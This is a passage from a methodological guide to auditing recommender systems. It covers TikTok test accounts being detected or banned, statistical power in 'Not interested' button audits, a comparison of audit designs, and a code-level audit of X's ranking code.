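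### A platform that changes or recognises the test

Even when matched accounts run at the same time, the effect size they measure may apply only to that week's version of the platform. Meta's emergency changes during the 2020 election study created this problem. Plotting the comparison accounts' feeds day by day can help, since a sudden shift in all of them suggests the platform or the news has changed.

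A company's A/B tests can also put one of two test accounts on a different ranking, so that half the data comes from a different system. This is another reason to run more accounts.

Mosnar and colleagues had to repair their software several times because TikTok changed the structure of its pages during the study. Rebuilding and repeating the earlier audits took about nine person-months of work over five months. They also reran some tests soon afterwards with new accounts and found no significant differences, which is good evidence that those results weren't due to chance in a single pair of accounts.

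Platforms may also detect test accounts and treat them differently, as Meßmer and Degeling warn in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of their tests and another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the audit couldn't run. The researchers suspect their proxy servers were the cause. These servers are supposed to make an account appear to be in a chosen country, but some turned out to be somewhere else.

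An account that the platform has recognised as automated but not banned is harder to spot. Kaplan and colleagues found that TikTok treated cloned accounts like the original, but the original was automated too, so they would also have matched if TikTok had recognised all of them. In that case, the button's effect would be real for automated accounts but might differ for people. For comparison, auditors could have people operate a few accounts by hand on ordinary phones, following the same instructions as the scripts.

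### Effects too small to notice or to find

With enough data, a tiny effect becomes statistically significant. Suppose pressing "Not interested" lowers the share of cooking videos in the feed from 10% to 9%, and a tester records 20,000 independent videos in each group. The difference has a z-score of 3.4, well above the cut-off for significance at the 99% level. But someone who watches 90 videos a day would see about eight cooking videos instead of nine, and would reasonably say the button does nothing.

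The effect in the TikTok cooking test was much larger. Based on the observed shares, an account shown 90 videos a day would get about 27 cooking videos if it watches them, 14 if it skips them and four if it presses the button. Most people would notice that difference, even if they had hoped the topic would disappear.

Small audits, by contrast, can miss effects that matter. In five of the fifteen main TikTok runs, the researchers found no clear difference between pressing the button and skipping. But if the skipping accounts in a run had received 40 cooking videos out of 400 and the pressing accounts 21, the result would have counted as no clear difference, even though the button had nearly halved the number of cooking videos that remained. Those five runs therefore don't establish that skipping works as well as the button.

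Ibrahim and Girmay estimate the largest gap they could have missed. They measure the gap as the chance that a random account from one side has greater reach than a random account from the other, which would be 50% if the sides were equal. On the two topics with enough data, they could rule out figures above about 75%. This is good evidence against severe suppression, but it doesn't rule out one side losing 65% of these comparisons, which would still be grounds for a serious complaint.

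### What each design can show

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research organisation, surveyed six audit methods and found that they answer different questions. Auditors studying stated preferences need to distinguish three questions: whether a signal has an effect, how large that effect is for real users, and why the system responds as it does.

| Design | Does the signal have an effect? | How large is it for real users? | Why? |
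|---|---|---|---|
| Matched automated accounts | Yes, for the scripted behaviour | No | No |
| Accounts run by AI agents | Yes, including differences between kinds of user | Only if agents behave like people | No |
| Volunteers assigned at random | Yes | For the volunteers | No |
| Donated records | Rarely, since users chose their own actions | No, but they describe real feeds | No |
| Published code | For hard rules that are in use | No | In part |
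| Experiment by the platform | Yes | Yes, for the version and users it tested | In part, with internal records |

A researcher can randomly choose which test accounts press "Not interested", so a reliable difference between the groups shows that pressing the button had an effect, at least for accounts like those. Ibrahim and Girmay would reserve causal claims for randomised experiments on the platform itself. That standard is too strict for testing a button, but it is right for their question, because outsiders can't randomly assign a creator's politics, audience or language.

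None of these outside tests can show why the feed changed. If cooking videos disappear after several presses, TikTok may have stopped gathering them as candidates, given them lower scores or filtered out the creators whose videos the account rejected. The feed could look the same in all three cases.

Source code can narrow down the explanations, but only if the platform still runs it. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid blue tick by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. *A Code-Level Audit of X* reports that the 2025 release had dropped those boosts or kept them only in code that no longer ran. Unused code in that release also contained 36 references to missing settings, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for undisclosed parts of the live system. The audit found 13 places where code in use depended on something X hadn't published, including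 the ranking models.

The audit proposes asking X to score the same posts with and without a blue tick to learn how much the tick counts. The same test would work for "Not interested". A researcher with access under Article 40 could ask a platform to remove one press of "Not interested" from a user's history and score the same cooking posts again. If their scores rise, the press had been lowering them. If the scores stay the same but more cooking posts appear among the candidates, the press had been affecting which posts the system gathered.
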